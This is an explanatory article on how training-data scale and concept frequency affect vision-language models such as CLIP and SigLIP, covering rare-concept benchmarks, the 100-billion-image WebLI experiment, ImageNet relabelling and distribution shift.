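How much a thousand examples are worth, compared with ten, is something researchers can measure. The largest attempt is by Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests. Most were names of things, such as "tench", but some were activities, such as "brushing teeth". They counted each concept in five public training sets, the largest of which was LAION-400M with about 400 million image-text pairs:

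1. Software put the words of every caption into their dictionary form and recorded which captions contained each word. For a concept of several words, it kept the captions that contained all of them.
2. A pretrained tagging model looked for each concept in every image, with the help of a short description that GPT-4 had written. The team set a strict threshold, because it preferred missing some images to counting wrong ones.
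3. The count for a concept was the number of pairs in which both the caption and the image contained it.

They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, ten of them CLIP networks and 24 of them programs that generate images from text. For the CLIP networks, average accuracy followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(count)

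Each tenfold increase in examples of a concept adds about the same number of points to a model's performance, which is what "exponential data" means in the title of "No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data". The pattern held for classification and for matching images with captions, and with several wordings of the class names. It also held whether the team counted examples in captions alone, in images alone or in both.

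The evidence for image generators is weaker. Automatic scores rose with the number of training examples, but human ratings from an earlier benchmark showed inconsistent trends. The team therefore asked six volunteers to judge portraits of 360 public figures made by one generator, Stable Diffusion. Portraits scored better when the person's name appeared more often in the training captions.

The average accuracies for one CLIP design, ViT-B/16, look like this:

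| Training set | No examples counted | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million pairs) | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

Along each row, a tenfold increase in examples adds between 4 and 14 points. In the column for concepts with 100 to 1,000 examples, the score is 27.5% after training on CC-3M and 61.3% after training on LAION-400M. A network must therefore learn a good deal about a concept from pictures of other things, so there is no fixed number of examples that an object needs.

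The concepts with no counted examples scored 51.8% after training on LAION-400M, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network recognises only what it has seen often. Some of those concepts were surely in the data, since the strict threshold missed images, so Udandarao and colleagues left them out of their main results. But a network that has learned the word "finch" and seen many finches also has a fair chance of recognising a species it has never seen.

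Scores on rare concepts also depend on network size. After training on LAION-400M, the largest CLIP network scored higher on concepts with 1 to 10 examples (58.9%) than the smallest did on concepts with 100 to 1,000 (56.0%).

### Two controls

Networks might recognize frequent concepts well only because, with many training images of a concept, some are likely to closely resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a network trained on 150 million LAION images, the remainder of a 200 million image set after the 50 million most similar to the test images were removed. Accuracy fell a lot overall, but it still rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images of a concept, so near-copies can't explain the trend.

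The other control used SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million artificial images with artificial captions, whose makers chose a different mix of concepts from the web's. The trend appeared there too, so it probably doesn't come from some peculiarity of web crawls. The result is weaker evidence on whether rare things have worse pictures, because the program that made the images presumably learned from web images itself. Udandarao and colleagues found that such programs often draw rare things wrongly.

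### A test made of rare things

Counts of the same concepts in the four training sets used for CLIP had correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, even though the sets had different sources and filters. A new crawl will therefore probably have few examples of the same concepts. Udandarao and colleagues used this observation to build a test called *Let It Wag!*, which covers 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Half of them have fewer than about 100 matching image-text pairs in LAION-400M. The 130,000 test photographs come from Flickr and two search engines. The team used only images dated after January 2023, to limit overlap with training sets, and checked the labels by hand.

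All 40 CLIP-type models in the 2024 comparison scored lower on *Let It Wag!* than on ImageNet, by 12 to 37 points:

| Training set | Network | Weights | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP data | ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 68.3% | 37.9% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 67.0% | 39.1% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 70.2% | 44.2% |
| DataComp's best filtered set | ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 73.5% | 52.9% |
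| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 2.5 billion | 80.1% | 63.5% |
| DataComp, with a stricter learned filter | ViT-H/14 | 1 billion | 83.4% | 71.9% |

The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on *Let It Wag!* narrows as models improve. For the better models, each additional point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 points on *Let It Wag!*. Enlarging the network from ViT-B/16 to bigG/14 while training on the same LAION-2B images added 19 points on the rare concepts. Training the same network on DataComp's set instead of LAION-2B also added nearly nine points, although DataComp's set has about 40% fewer image-text pairs.

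Rarity can't account for the whole gap between the two tests. Many of the 290 concepts are hard to tell apart, such as the Airbus A310 and A300B4, or the many small American birds. Even a person who had seen plenty of examples would struggle with some of them.

### Rare or just difficult

This objection also applies to the main result. Udandarao and colleagues compared different concepts, and rare concepts may differ from common ones in difficulty, in the quality of their captions or in what people call them. Isolating the effect of frequency would require changing how often the same concept appears in a network's training data while keeping everything else fixed.

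In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found only a weak correlation, across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, between how often a class appears in the training set and how accurately CLIP recognises it. The correlation was weaker for larger training sets. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on labels depended much more on frequency. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training in batches, where a picture of a rare thing is compared with only some of the common classes at a time. When they trained the ordinary classifier against a random subset of the classes at each step, it also became less biased towards common classes.

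Part of the disagreement probably comes from averaging. Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts by frequency and plotted each group's average, and these averages can form a neat line even when individual concepts are scattered widely around it. In that case, frequency can predict the average of a few hundred concepts well but any single concept poorly.

Wen and colleagues also point out that more data cannot fix some errors, because ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Networks trained on 400 million pairs or more mostly failed by confusing a class with its few closest neighbours, whereas those trained on 12 to 15 million pairs failed to separate the difficult classes from most others. In a more direct test, Wen and colleagues cut the rarest classes in a small captioned set to one example or none. CLIP trained from scratch failed on those classes, but did much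 better when it started with a text network already trained on a far larger collection.

A concept can look rare because the test uses a word for it that few people write. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted how often ImageNet's classes appear in LAION's captions, using a language model to list synonyms and remove false matches such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". Frequency correlated strongly with accuracy, and CLIP scored below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake. But "ATM" is ten times as common in LAION as "cash machine", ImageNet's name for the same object, and using the more common name raised accuracy without any new images.

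Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, come closest to the missing experiment. They sorted a training set into groups of similar images and varied how often the network saw each group. A group of c images received a share of the training in proportion to c^α. With α at 1, this is random sampling. With α at 0.2, a group a thousand times larger than another gets only four times as many images, and with α at 0 all groups get the same number. Every run in this table processed 106 million images:

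| α | 2 | 1 (random) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 (all groups equal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.4% | 33.8% | 36.9% | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| *Let It Wag!* | 5.1% | 13.4% | 17.5% | 20.2% | 19.5% |

Accuracy on the rare concepts rose with their share of the training until the groups had nearly equal shares. In a longer comparison, where every run drew a fresh half of 130 million pairs on each pass, *Let It Wag!* accuracy was 36.2% with random sampling and 46.5% with α = 0.2. ImageNet accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2%. Both runs used the same network, pool and number of images seen, so frequency itself affects accuracy. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of different examples, because the small groups grew by repetition while the large groups shrank. Equal shares gave slightly lower accuracy than α = 0.2, and Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, likewise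 found that favouring rare concepts too strongly can lower accuracy.

### Unseen combinations

There are far more combinations of objects than objects, so a network that needed separate examples of every combination would face a much longer tail of rare cases. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP needs such examples, using images and captions whose objects all appeared in the training set but never together. CLIP found the right image for these captions about as often as for captions with familiar combinations.

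How often it succeeded depended on the geometric mean of the objects' counts. If one object has a million training examples and the other has 100, the geometric mean is √(1,000,000 × 100), or 10,000. Multiplying either count by ten raises the mean by a factor of about 3.2, but this takes 9 million more images of the common object and only 900 more of the rare one. The team suggests balancing the objects in a training set instead of simply enlarging it.

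### Newer models

Liang and colleagues reported the newest *Let It Wag!* scores in July 2026. Their best ViT-B/16 reached 52.0% after about 300 hours of GPU time, while OpenAI's network of the same design reached 37.9% after more than 10,000 hours. Their score is still slightly below the 52.9% that the same design reached in 2024 when trained on DataComp's dataset. These networks are all small, so their scores don't show how the largest current encoders would perform.

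In *What Remains OOD?* (October 2026), Luo, Yang and colleagues tested 37 image-text models on pictures of 560 unusual concepts, including recent things, fictional things and things from cultures that web data covers poorly. A model counted as recognising a concept if it rated the concept's name as more similar to the picture than to almost any ordinary photograph. No model recognised more than 60% of the image-name pairs in the harder half of the test. The average there was 48.4% for models released in 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025.

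Luo and colleagues did not count how often the concepts appear in any training set, so their results are evidence about unusual things in general. They also chose the harder pairs because a 2021 CLIP network gave them low similarity scores, which was bound to lower the accuracy of older CLIP-like models. Even so, progress since 2022 has been slow. Google's SigLIP 2 encoders averaged 52.4% on the harder pairs, up from 44.9% for the first SigLIP.

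### What a larger crawl does for the tail

Randomly sampling more images from the web increases the number of examples of every object by the same factor. With ten times as many images, an object with 10 examples would have 100, and one with a million would have 10 million. If accuracy follows the straight line above, both gain b points and the gap between them stays the same, at least until the common object nears its maximum accuracy.

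Comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B gives a rough check on this. LAION-2B has about 5.8 times as many pairs, which is about three quarters of a tenfold step on a log scale. In the LAION-400M row of the table by number of examples, accuracy for ViT-B/16 rises by about 6 points per tenfold step, which predicts a gain of about 4.7 points on rare concepts. The actual gain on *Let It Wag!* was 5.1 points. For a larger network, ViT-L/14, the same calculation predicts 4.5 points, and the gain was 4.4. The calculation fails for ViT-B/32, where it predicts 4.7 points and the gain was 8.9. The LAION-2B networks may also have trained for longer, so part of the gain may not come from the extra images.

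At 6 points per tenfold increase, an object that appears in one of every 100 million images gains about 12 points when a collection grows from one billion images to 100 billion. Such objects may account for the gains that Wang and colleagues saw on cultural diversity tests at 100 billion images.

Rebalancing a dataset or searching for particular objects is much more efficient than collecting more images at random. JFT-300M has 131 images of train conductors. Collecting ten times as many by random sampling would take another 2.7 billion images, while a search for train conductors needs to find only 1,179. But a search works only if someone knows that train conductors are scarce in the dataset and enough pictures of them exist. According to Parashar and colleagues, more than half of the 500,000 searches behind the MetaCLIP collection found fewer than 50 image-text pairs, including the searches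 for gyromitra, a fungus, and the poke bonnet, an old kind of hat.

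## The hundred-billion-image experiment

If random sampling adds examples of rare and common things at the same rate, a very large random collection should still improve performance on rare things after performance on common ones has levelled off. Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind released the largest direct test of this in February 2025, and a revised version appeared in 2026 in the Findings of CVPR, a computer vision conference. The largest collections of image-text pairs reported before this work had about 10 billion pairs.

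### Nine networks, equal training

The team collected 100 billion images from the web, each with its alt text and page title, and called the set WebLI-100B. It removed harmful images, personal information and near-copies of images used in more than 90 tests, but did no other filtering and kept every language. It then drew random samples of 10 billion and one billion images, so all three sets should contain the same mix of subjects and the same share of bad captions.

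On each set, the team trained Vision Transformers of three sizes, B/16, L/16 and H/14, the largest with about 600 million weights. All nine models used contrastive training with the yes-or-no loss of SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2. Every run ended after 100 billion pairs, counting repeats. At nine points in each run, starting at 3 billion pairs, the team lowered the learning rate as if training were about to end and tested the result, so each combination of dataset and model size has a curve as well as a final score.

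### Standard tests

These are the zero-shot errors on ImageNet at the end of training:

| Network | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 41.2% | 39.4% | 39.0% |
| L | 31.2% | 29.7% | 28.5% |
| H | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |

For the largest network, the first tenfold increase in training images cut the error rate by four percentage points. The second cut it by 0.7 points, or about 350 of the 50,000 test photographs. Replacing network L with network H, with both trained on the full set of images, cut it by 3.6 points.

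ImageNet was one of 15 standard tests, which also covered pets, birds, cars, textures and matching images with captions. H's average error across all 15 was 27.3% with the smallest training set and 24.5% with each of the two larger ones. Across three networks and 15 tests, the largest set gave better results than the middle one in 26 of 45 comparisons and worse results in 19. A statistical test on the standard benchmarks gave a p-value of 0.9, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about nine times in ten.

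The extra 90 billion images probably did improve performance slightly on ImageNet. Error there fell by between 0.4 and 1.2 points for all three networks, in both the zero-shot and 10-shot tests. This gain isn't visible across the other tests.

### Household photographs and rare languages

The team also ran a second group of tests meant to measure cultural diversity. In some, a network has to name objects or landmarks from many countries, and in others it has to identify where a photograph comes from after ten labelled examples per country or region.

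On Dollar Street's household photographs, the L network named the right country 35.9% of the time after training on 10 billion pairs and 41.7% after training on 100 billion. The H network improved from 40.9% to 46.3%. Across all the cultural tests and network sizes, the larger set did better in 16 of 18 comparisons, and Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.002.

Most of this gain from the extra images is in telling where a photograph was taken. H's error in naming the objects in Dollar Street's photographs fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%, and L's rose from 48.1% to 49.0%.

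For languages, the team used 3,600 images with captions that people had written in 36 languages. The networks had to find the right caption for an image and the right image for a caption. The table gives the points of error removed by going from 10 billion pairs to 100 billion:

| Network | Seven rare languages | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| L | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| H | 2.8 | 1.3 |

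Every network improved more on the rare languages, and the gap was wider for the largest network than for L. Part of this gap comes from measuring gains in points, since error was much higher on the rare languages. As a share of the error that remained, L improved by 2.8% on both groups. The second tenfold increase helped much less than the first, which cut H's error on the rare languages by 12.9 points.

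The 2026 version reports only a weak correlation between a task's starting error rate and its gain from more images. For H, the error rate started at about 60% both for matching English captions to COCO images and for matching Bengali captions to images, but the extra images cut it by one point on the English task and 4.5 points on the Bengali task.

### What the curves show before any image repeats

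The intermediate scores help show what caused these gains. For the first 10 billion pairs, networks training on the 10-billion and 100-billion sets both see only new pairs, drawn at random from the same web pages, so they should score about the same. The larger set can help only after that, when one network starts to repeat images and the other continues to get new ones.

| Accuracy of H | After 10 billion seen: smaller set / larger set | After 100 billion seen: smaller set / larger set |
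|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 70.4% / 70.5% | 74.4% / 75.1% |
| Finding the Telugu caption for an image | 16.2% / 17.5% | 26.9% / 34.7% |
| Naming the country, Dollar Street | 37.2% / 42.2% | 40.9% / 46.3% |

ImageNet and Telugu behave as expected, but Dollar Street doesn't. H was already five points better with the larger set before either network had repeated an image, and its lead at the end was 5.4 points. B's lead was 4.1 points early on and 3.7 at the end. Only L's lead grew much, from 1.6 points to 5.8. So for B and H, most of the gain at placing household photographs must come from something other than the number of different images, perhaps chance or an unnoticed difference between the samples. The low p-value can't rule this out, because it is evidence only that the scores differ, not of why. Wang and colleagues attribute the gains partly to rare cultural concepts that stand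 out only in a very large collection, which fits L's result better than the other two.

The Telugu results are the clearest evidence that more data alone can help. About 0.036% of the pages are in Telugu, so the full collection has roughly 36 million Telugu pairs, the middle one 3.6 million and the smallest 360,000. Each of the three runs trained the network on about 36 million Telugu pairs, counting repeats. The H model found the right caption 3.6% of the time when trained on 360,000 pairs shown 100 times each, and 34.7% of the time when all the pairs were different.

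On ImageNet, a common task, repeating the 10-billion set helped H almost as much as new images did. Between 33 billion and 100 billion pairs seen, H gained 1.7 points from new images and 1.4 points from repeating the 10-billion set (about three passes to ten). Over the same stretch, repeating the one-billion set up to 100 passes lowered H's accuracy from 71.0% to 70.4%.

### Bias and transfer to a model that writes text

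Training on more images did not reduce the networks' bias toward the label "Male". Given only the labels "Male" and "Female" for random ImageNet photographs, which mostly show objects and animals, the networks assigned "Male" about 85% of the time. The nine results range from 83% to 88%, with no trend as the data grew.

Associations between gender and occupation also persisted. When H was trained on 10 billion pairs, the probability that it matched a photograph of a face to "nurse" rather than "doctor" was 0.66 for women and 0.11 for men. With 100 billion pairs, the figures were 0.65 and 0.16. Random sampling gives both sets the same mix of captions, so there was little reason to expect a stereotype in the captions to fade.

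Wang and colleagues report smaller differences in accuracy between groups, but the evidence is weak. H correctly named 66% of the objects in Dollar Street's richest homes and 34% of those in the poorest. This gap of about 32 points was the same with one billion pairs as with 100 billion. On GeoDE, a set of photographs from six world regions, the gap between the best and worst region narrowed for every network when the data grew from 10 billion pairs to 100 billion. For B it fell from 5.5 points to 4.4, but accuracy in Africa rose by only 0.4 points while accuracy in Europe fell by 0.7.

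The team also tested the networks as the vision part of PaliGemma, a Google model that takes in an image and writes text. It attached the three versions of L, trained PaliGemma further on 50 million examples, and then fine-tuned it for tasks such as captioning photographs and answering questions about charts. It did this once with the vision network frozen and once with its weights free to change. The average scores for one, 10 and 100 billion pairs were 75.1, 73.7 and 75.3 in one arrangement and 73.6, 72.7 and 73.9 in the other. The 10-billion-pair version scored lowest both times, which suggests random variation of at least a point, and the largest set beat the smallest by only 0.2 and 0.3 points.

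This may understate the benefit of the extra data, because the team gave PaliGemma images only 224 pixels wide, and a scanned page is mostly illegible at that size. Scores on questions about documents were between 22 and 26 in all six runs, regardless of what the vision network had learned.

### What the fitted ceilings mean

For every combination of network, training set and test, the team fitted a curve using the recipe of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, with the number of images seen as x. These are the fitted floors under the zero-shot ImageNet error:

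| Network | Floor, 10 billion pairs | Floor, 100 billion pairs | Measured error, 100 billion pairs | Floor as a share of that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 38.5% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 97% |
| L | 29.0% | 27.1% | 28.5% | 95% |
| H | 24.5% | 23.3% | 24.9% | 94% |

The runs on 100 billion pairs never repeated an image, so their curves can also be used to estimate the effect of adding new images. H's error is 1.6 points above its floor. With the fitted exponent of 0.52, training on a trillion images with ten times the computing would shrink that gap to about 0.5 points, for an error of 23.8%, roughly one point lower than now. On this estimate, 94% of H's present error would remain however many images were added.

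Enlarging the network lowers the floor much more than adding data does. Going from B to L lowers it by 10.8 points and from L to H by 3.8, while ten times as much data lowers it by 0.6 to 1.9 points. Across all the standard tests, the team found no significant difference between the floors for the two larger datasets (p = 0.09).

It would be too quick to blame the whole floor on the size of the network. A formula from Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, helps to separate the possible causes:

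loss = E + (L₀ − E) · h ÷ (1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/D^δ

N is the number of weights, T the number of examples seen, and D the number of unique examples. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The three parts of h account for a network that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, which increases with more weights and decreases with more unique examples.

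In the runs on 100 billion pairs, T and D grow together, so the last two parts of h shrink towards zero as training continues. What remains is E plus the effect of the network's size, and a curve with only one variable merges the two into a single floor. E doesn't belong to the task alone, either. Bryant and Liu stress that a fit holds only for one family of networks, one source of data and one training recipe, because the fitted constants absorb all three. Some of H's 23.3% therefore comes from its size, and the rest from the noisy captions, the small images, the training method and the errors in ImageNet's own labels. (They tested the formula on images only with small collections, so it is useful here for reasoning and not for numbers.)

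The fitted floors are also uncertain, because each curve is based on at most nine points and quite different exponents can fit the same points. For H trained on one billion pairs and tested on placing photographs by world region, the fitted exponent is 0.00, which describes a curve that never falls, yet the fitted floor is 4.5 points below the measured error. On ImageNet, H trained on the same pairs has a fitted floor of 26.7%, although its error had begun to rise by the end of training, from 29.0% to 29.6%. The formula cannot capture this rise because it only allows error to fall.

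### How far the result carries

The 2026 version keeps the main results. It corrects the share of rare languages in the data from 0.5% to 0.8% and adds the intermediate scores. It also explains that the ImageNet scores are lower than those of the public OpenCLIP networks because the data is multilingual and almost unfiltered, and because the team dropped half of the tokens (the pieces into which a network cuts its input) to save computing.

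The data was deliberately left unfiltered, because filtering would have mixed the effect of quality with that of quantity. The experiment therefore measures the value of 90 billion more unfiltered pairs and gives little evidence about the value of 90 billion good ones. The difference is large on ImageNet. H reached 75.1% after training on 100 billion raw pairs, while a model trained on the best filtered set of Gadre and colleagues, which favoured pictures like ImageNet's, reached 79.2% after seeing about an eighth as many images.

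Wang and colleagues argue that network size was not a bottleneck, because a shortage of weights would hurt rare cultural concepts most, and scores on those kept improving. Their own numbers make this argument unconvincing. Going from L to H improved ImageNet results about five times as much as going from 10 to 100 billion pairs did for H, and the gain on rare languages more than doubled from the smallest network to the largest. The standard tests are better evidence for their view, because the average gain from the last tenfold increase in data was close to zero for B and H and 0.7 points for L, with no sign of growing with network size.

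Networks several times larger than H exist but have not been tested this way. Mishra and colleagues' larger network was still improving with new images at five billion. The training method may also matter, because Fan and colleagues' self-supervised networks kept improving at sizes where CLIP had levelled off. Wang and colleagues used contrastive training throughout, so their plateau on standard tests may not apply to networks that learn from images alone.

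## Where tests run out and where models still fail

A score can stop rising because the network has stopped learning anything useful, or because it is near the highest score the test allows. In the hundred-billion-image experiment, the largest network's ImageNet accuracy levelled off at about 75%, far too low for faults in the test to be the main cause. The best fine-tuned networks score around 90%, and faults in the test account for a good part of the remaining 10%.

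### ImageNet's wrong and ambiguous labels

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, trace many of the bad labels to ImageNet's workers checking one category at a time. A photograph of a desk may show a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse, but only the category under review was recorded as its label. Workers who saw no alternatives also accepted near misses, such as "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus. Some categories, such as "laptop" and "notebook", are practically duplicates, so even careful checking cannot separate them.

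The team relabelled the 50,000 validation images:

1. Nineteen vision models proposed labels. The team kept the six models that together gave few proposals but still covered 97% of the labels five experts had chosen for a sample of 256 images.
2. If all the models agreed with the old label, the team kept it. This settled about half of the images.
3. Five people looked at each remaining image with up to eight proposed labels side by side, and answered yes, no or maybe for each.
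4. A statistical method combined the answers, giving less weight to people who seemed to make more mistakes.

This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images, which had no labels left. A prediction now counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels.

Under this scoring, the old ImageNet labels are right 90.0% of the time, and two networks from 2019 were already slightly better, at about 90.5%. Progress also looks slower. Each extra point on the old labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

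The "desktop computer" class shows what happened to the other half-point. More than three quarters of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a classifier that picked one of the correct answers at random would match the old label about 30% of the time. One of the best networks matched it 71% of the time because it had learned which correct answer ImageNet's labelling procedure tends to favour, which is no use outside ImageNet.

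Most of the gain from web images remained after the relabelling. Pretraining on Instagram hashtags raised one network's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.7% on the old labels, and from 85.2% to 88.2% on the new ones.

### Leading scores since 2021

ImageNet scores have stayed near the 90.45% that Zhai and colleagues reached by fine-tuning in 2021. In 2025, DINOv3 scored 88.4% and Perception Encoder scored 89.3% with linear probes, and Xray-Visual reached 89.3% in 2026.

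A second relabelling, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why. Seven trained annotators checked the whole validation set, with suggestions from models. They found that a third of the images have more than one correct label and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Counting that 3.8%, about 12% of the old labels are wrong.

The old label is correct for 43,964 of the 50,000 images, or 87.9%. A classifier that always named something really in the picture could therefore score no more than 87.9% on the old labels, and it would reach that only by also guessing which of several correct answers ImageNet had picked. To get to 90%, a network has to reproduce some of the mistakes. (The true limit may be a little higher, since the annotators were not wildlife experts and some of their corrections may be wrong.)

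The scores below leave out the images that show no ImageNet class:

| Model | How it learned the classes | Old labels | New labels | One object, old label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained with ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| DINOv3 | Classifier trained with ImageNet's labels | 86.5% | 87.7% | 94.1% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | From web text | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% |
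| GPT-5.4, a language model that takes images | From general training | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% |

EVA-02's 91.3% was measured without some of the 50,000 images. Its score on all of them lies between 88% and 92%, depending on how it did on the omitted images, so 91.3% is not clearly a new record.

On the 2,763 single-object images whose old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 named the right object 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, although GPT-5.4 was far less accurate overall. This is consistent with EVA-02 having learned some of ImageNet's mistakes. However, the comparison may favor GPT-5.4 because the annotators saw suggestions from similar language models when they rechecked their work.

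### Pictures from somewhere else

A network can score as high as one test allows and still do badly on photographs of the same objects from another collection. Such a difference between training images and later ones is usually called distribution shift. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, demonstrated it with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 research collections to identify which collection a new image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% by chance, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

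A classifier could tell which of five collections a picture came from 61% of the time, against 20% by chance, even when the pictures were cropped to show only cars. Caltech's cars tended to be shown from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and LabelMe's cars were often behind small objects.

These habits reduce a program's performance on pictures from other collections. Torralba and Efros trained a program to find pictures containing cars, using 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, all from one collection. They then tested it on that collection and five others. Averaged over the six training collections, the average precision was 53.4 on the collection used for training and 27.5 on the others. The program trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 on ImageNet and 34.4 on the others.

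Torralba and Efros suggest several reasons why image collections differ. Collectors choose certain kinds of scene, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, and labellers disagree about what a word covers. Collections also differ in which pictures they use as examples of scenes without a car. The programs and training sets were small by later standards, but most of these collections came from the internet, so using web images was not enough to make them interchangeable. Collecting more pictures in the same way would repeat the same biases.

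### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues ran a much gentler version of this experiment, trying to make a second ImageNet test just like the first. They took photographs from Flickr, as ImageNet's builders had, limited them to a similar period, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. The new test had 10,000 images.

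Every model scored lower on them, mostly by 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The results lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Chance can't explain this, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about one point. The results also count against a more worrying explanation, that researchers had spent years adjusting their models to the old test. If that were the cause, the latest models should have gained little on the new images. But the slope of 1.11 means that each point gained on the old test brought slightly more than a point on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

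Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, models scored almost exactly as they had on the old test. Beyer and colleagues point to a later analysis that attributes the drop to a statistical bias in how the new test's images were selected. Under both explanations, accuracy is very sensitive to small choices in assembling a test. The new test has labeling errors too, and Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 labels are wrong.

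Networks trained on web-scale data closed part of the gap. For a model with CLIP's zero-shot accuracy of 76.2%, the line above predicts 64.4% on the new images. Radford and colleagues reported 70.1%, so the drop was about half the predicted size. Zhai and colleagues' network had an accuracy of 90.45%, for which the line predicts 80.2%. It scored 83.3%, so its drop was nearly a third smaller than predicted.

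CLIP's training data may not fully explain its advantage on shifted versions of ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by about nine points, but average accuracy across several shifted versions of the test did not rise. Much of CLIP's advantage on the shifted versions came from never having been fitted to ImageNet's particular pictures.

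Toys and drawings remain harder than photographs for every model that Volkov and colleagues tested. On the 410 single-object images of this kind, accuracy was lower than on single-object images in general by 7.3 points for DINOv3, 3.8 for the largest SigLIP 2 and 2.3 for GPT-5.4.

### X-rays and satellite images

Web photographs are a favourable case for data scaling, because most tests also consist of web photographs. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studied chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, and continued training two existing medical networks on between 30,000 and 3.5 million images each. MedImageInsight learns by matching X-rays with the doctors' reports, much as CLIP matches images with captions. RAD-DINO learns from the images alone, using DINOv2's method.

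The team then froze each network and trained a small classifier on its features to recognise conditions such as a collapsed lung. On a score much like average precision, MedImageInsight went from 50.3 before the extra training to 52.8 with 3.5 million images, and RAD-DINO from 49.6 to 50.4. The gains followed a power law:

score = α · x^k

Here x is the number of images and k is 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. Ten times as many X-rays therefore multiply the score by 1.028 for MedImageInsight and 1.009 for RAD-DINO. At that rate, raising MedImageInsight from 52.8 to 60 would take on the order of 100 billion X-rays. These small gains also partly reflect longer training, which lasted 20 minutes on the smallest set and 41 hours on the largest.

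Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. MedImageInsight's score for rib fractures rose from 45.1 to 51.8. RAD-DINO became much better at tracing feeding tubes, and its error distance fell from 38.9 to 24.8. But after training on all 3.5 million images, RAD-DINO's score for recognising conditions on a public set of X-rays from another source dropped from 60.2 to 57.7. Ilse and colleagues suspect that the network had adapted to one institution's images and lost some of what it had learned before. They recommend finding the weak tasks and choosing data for them rather than just collecting more.

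More satellite images brought similarly small gains. Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025), at the American research organisation MITRE, assembled more than a quadrillion pixels of commercial satellite imagery for *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*. They trained a network with 1.8 billion weights to fill in hidden patches, using datasets of 5,000 full satellite images and up. Ten times as many images lowered the loss by about 7% (a scaling exponent of 0.03). Increasing the network's size from 86 million to 1.8 billion weights made no measurable difference.

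This is weak evidence for a law. Three of the six runs got stuck early in training, and the fit is good only without them, which leaves three points. The loss measures how well a network fills in missing pixels, and Wickrema and colleagues did not check whether the networks also got better at a practical task such as finding buildings. They gave every network the same amount of training, which may have been too little for the larger ones.

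### Predicting activity in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists use vision networks as models of the brain, which provides another test that does not depend on human labels. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of brain recordings from macaques and people looking at pictures. For each network, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the recorded activity from the network's features, then tested it on pictures not used in the fit. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings allows, so a perfect score is 1.

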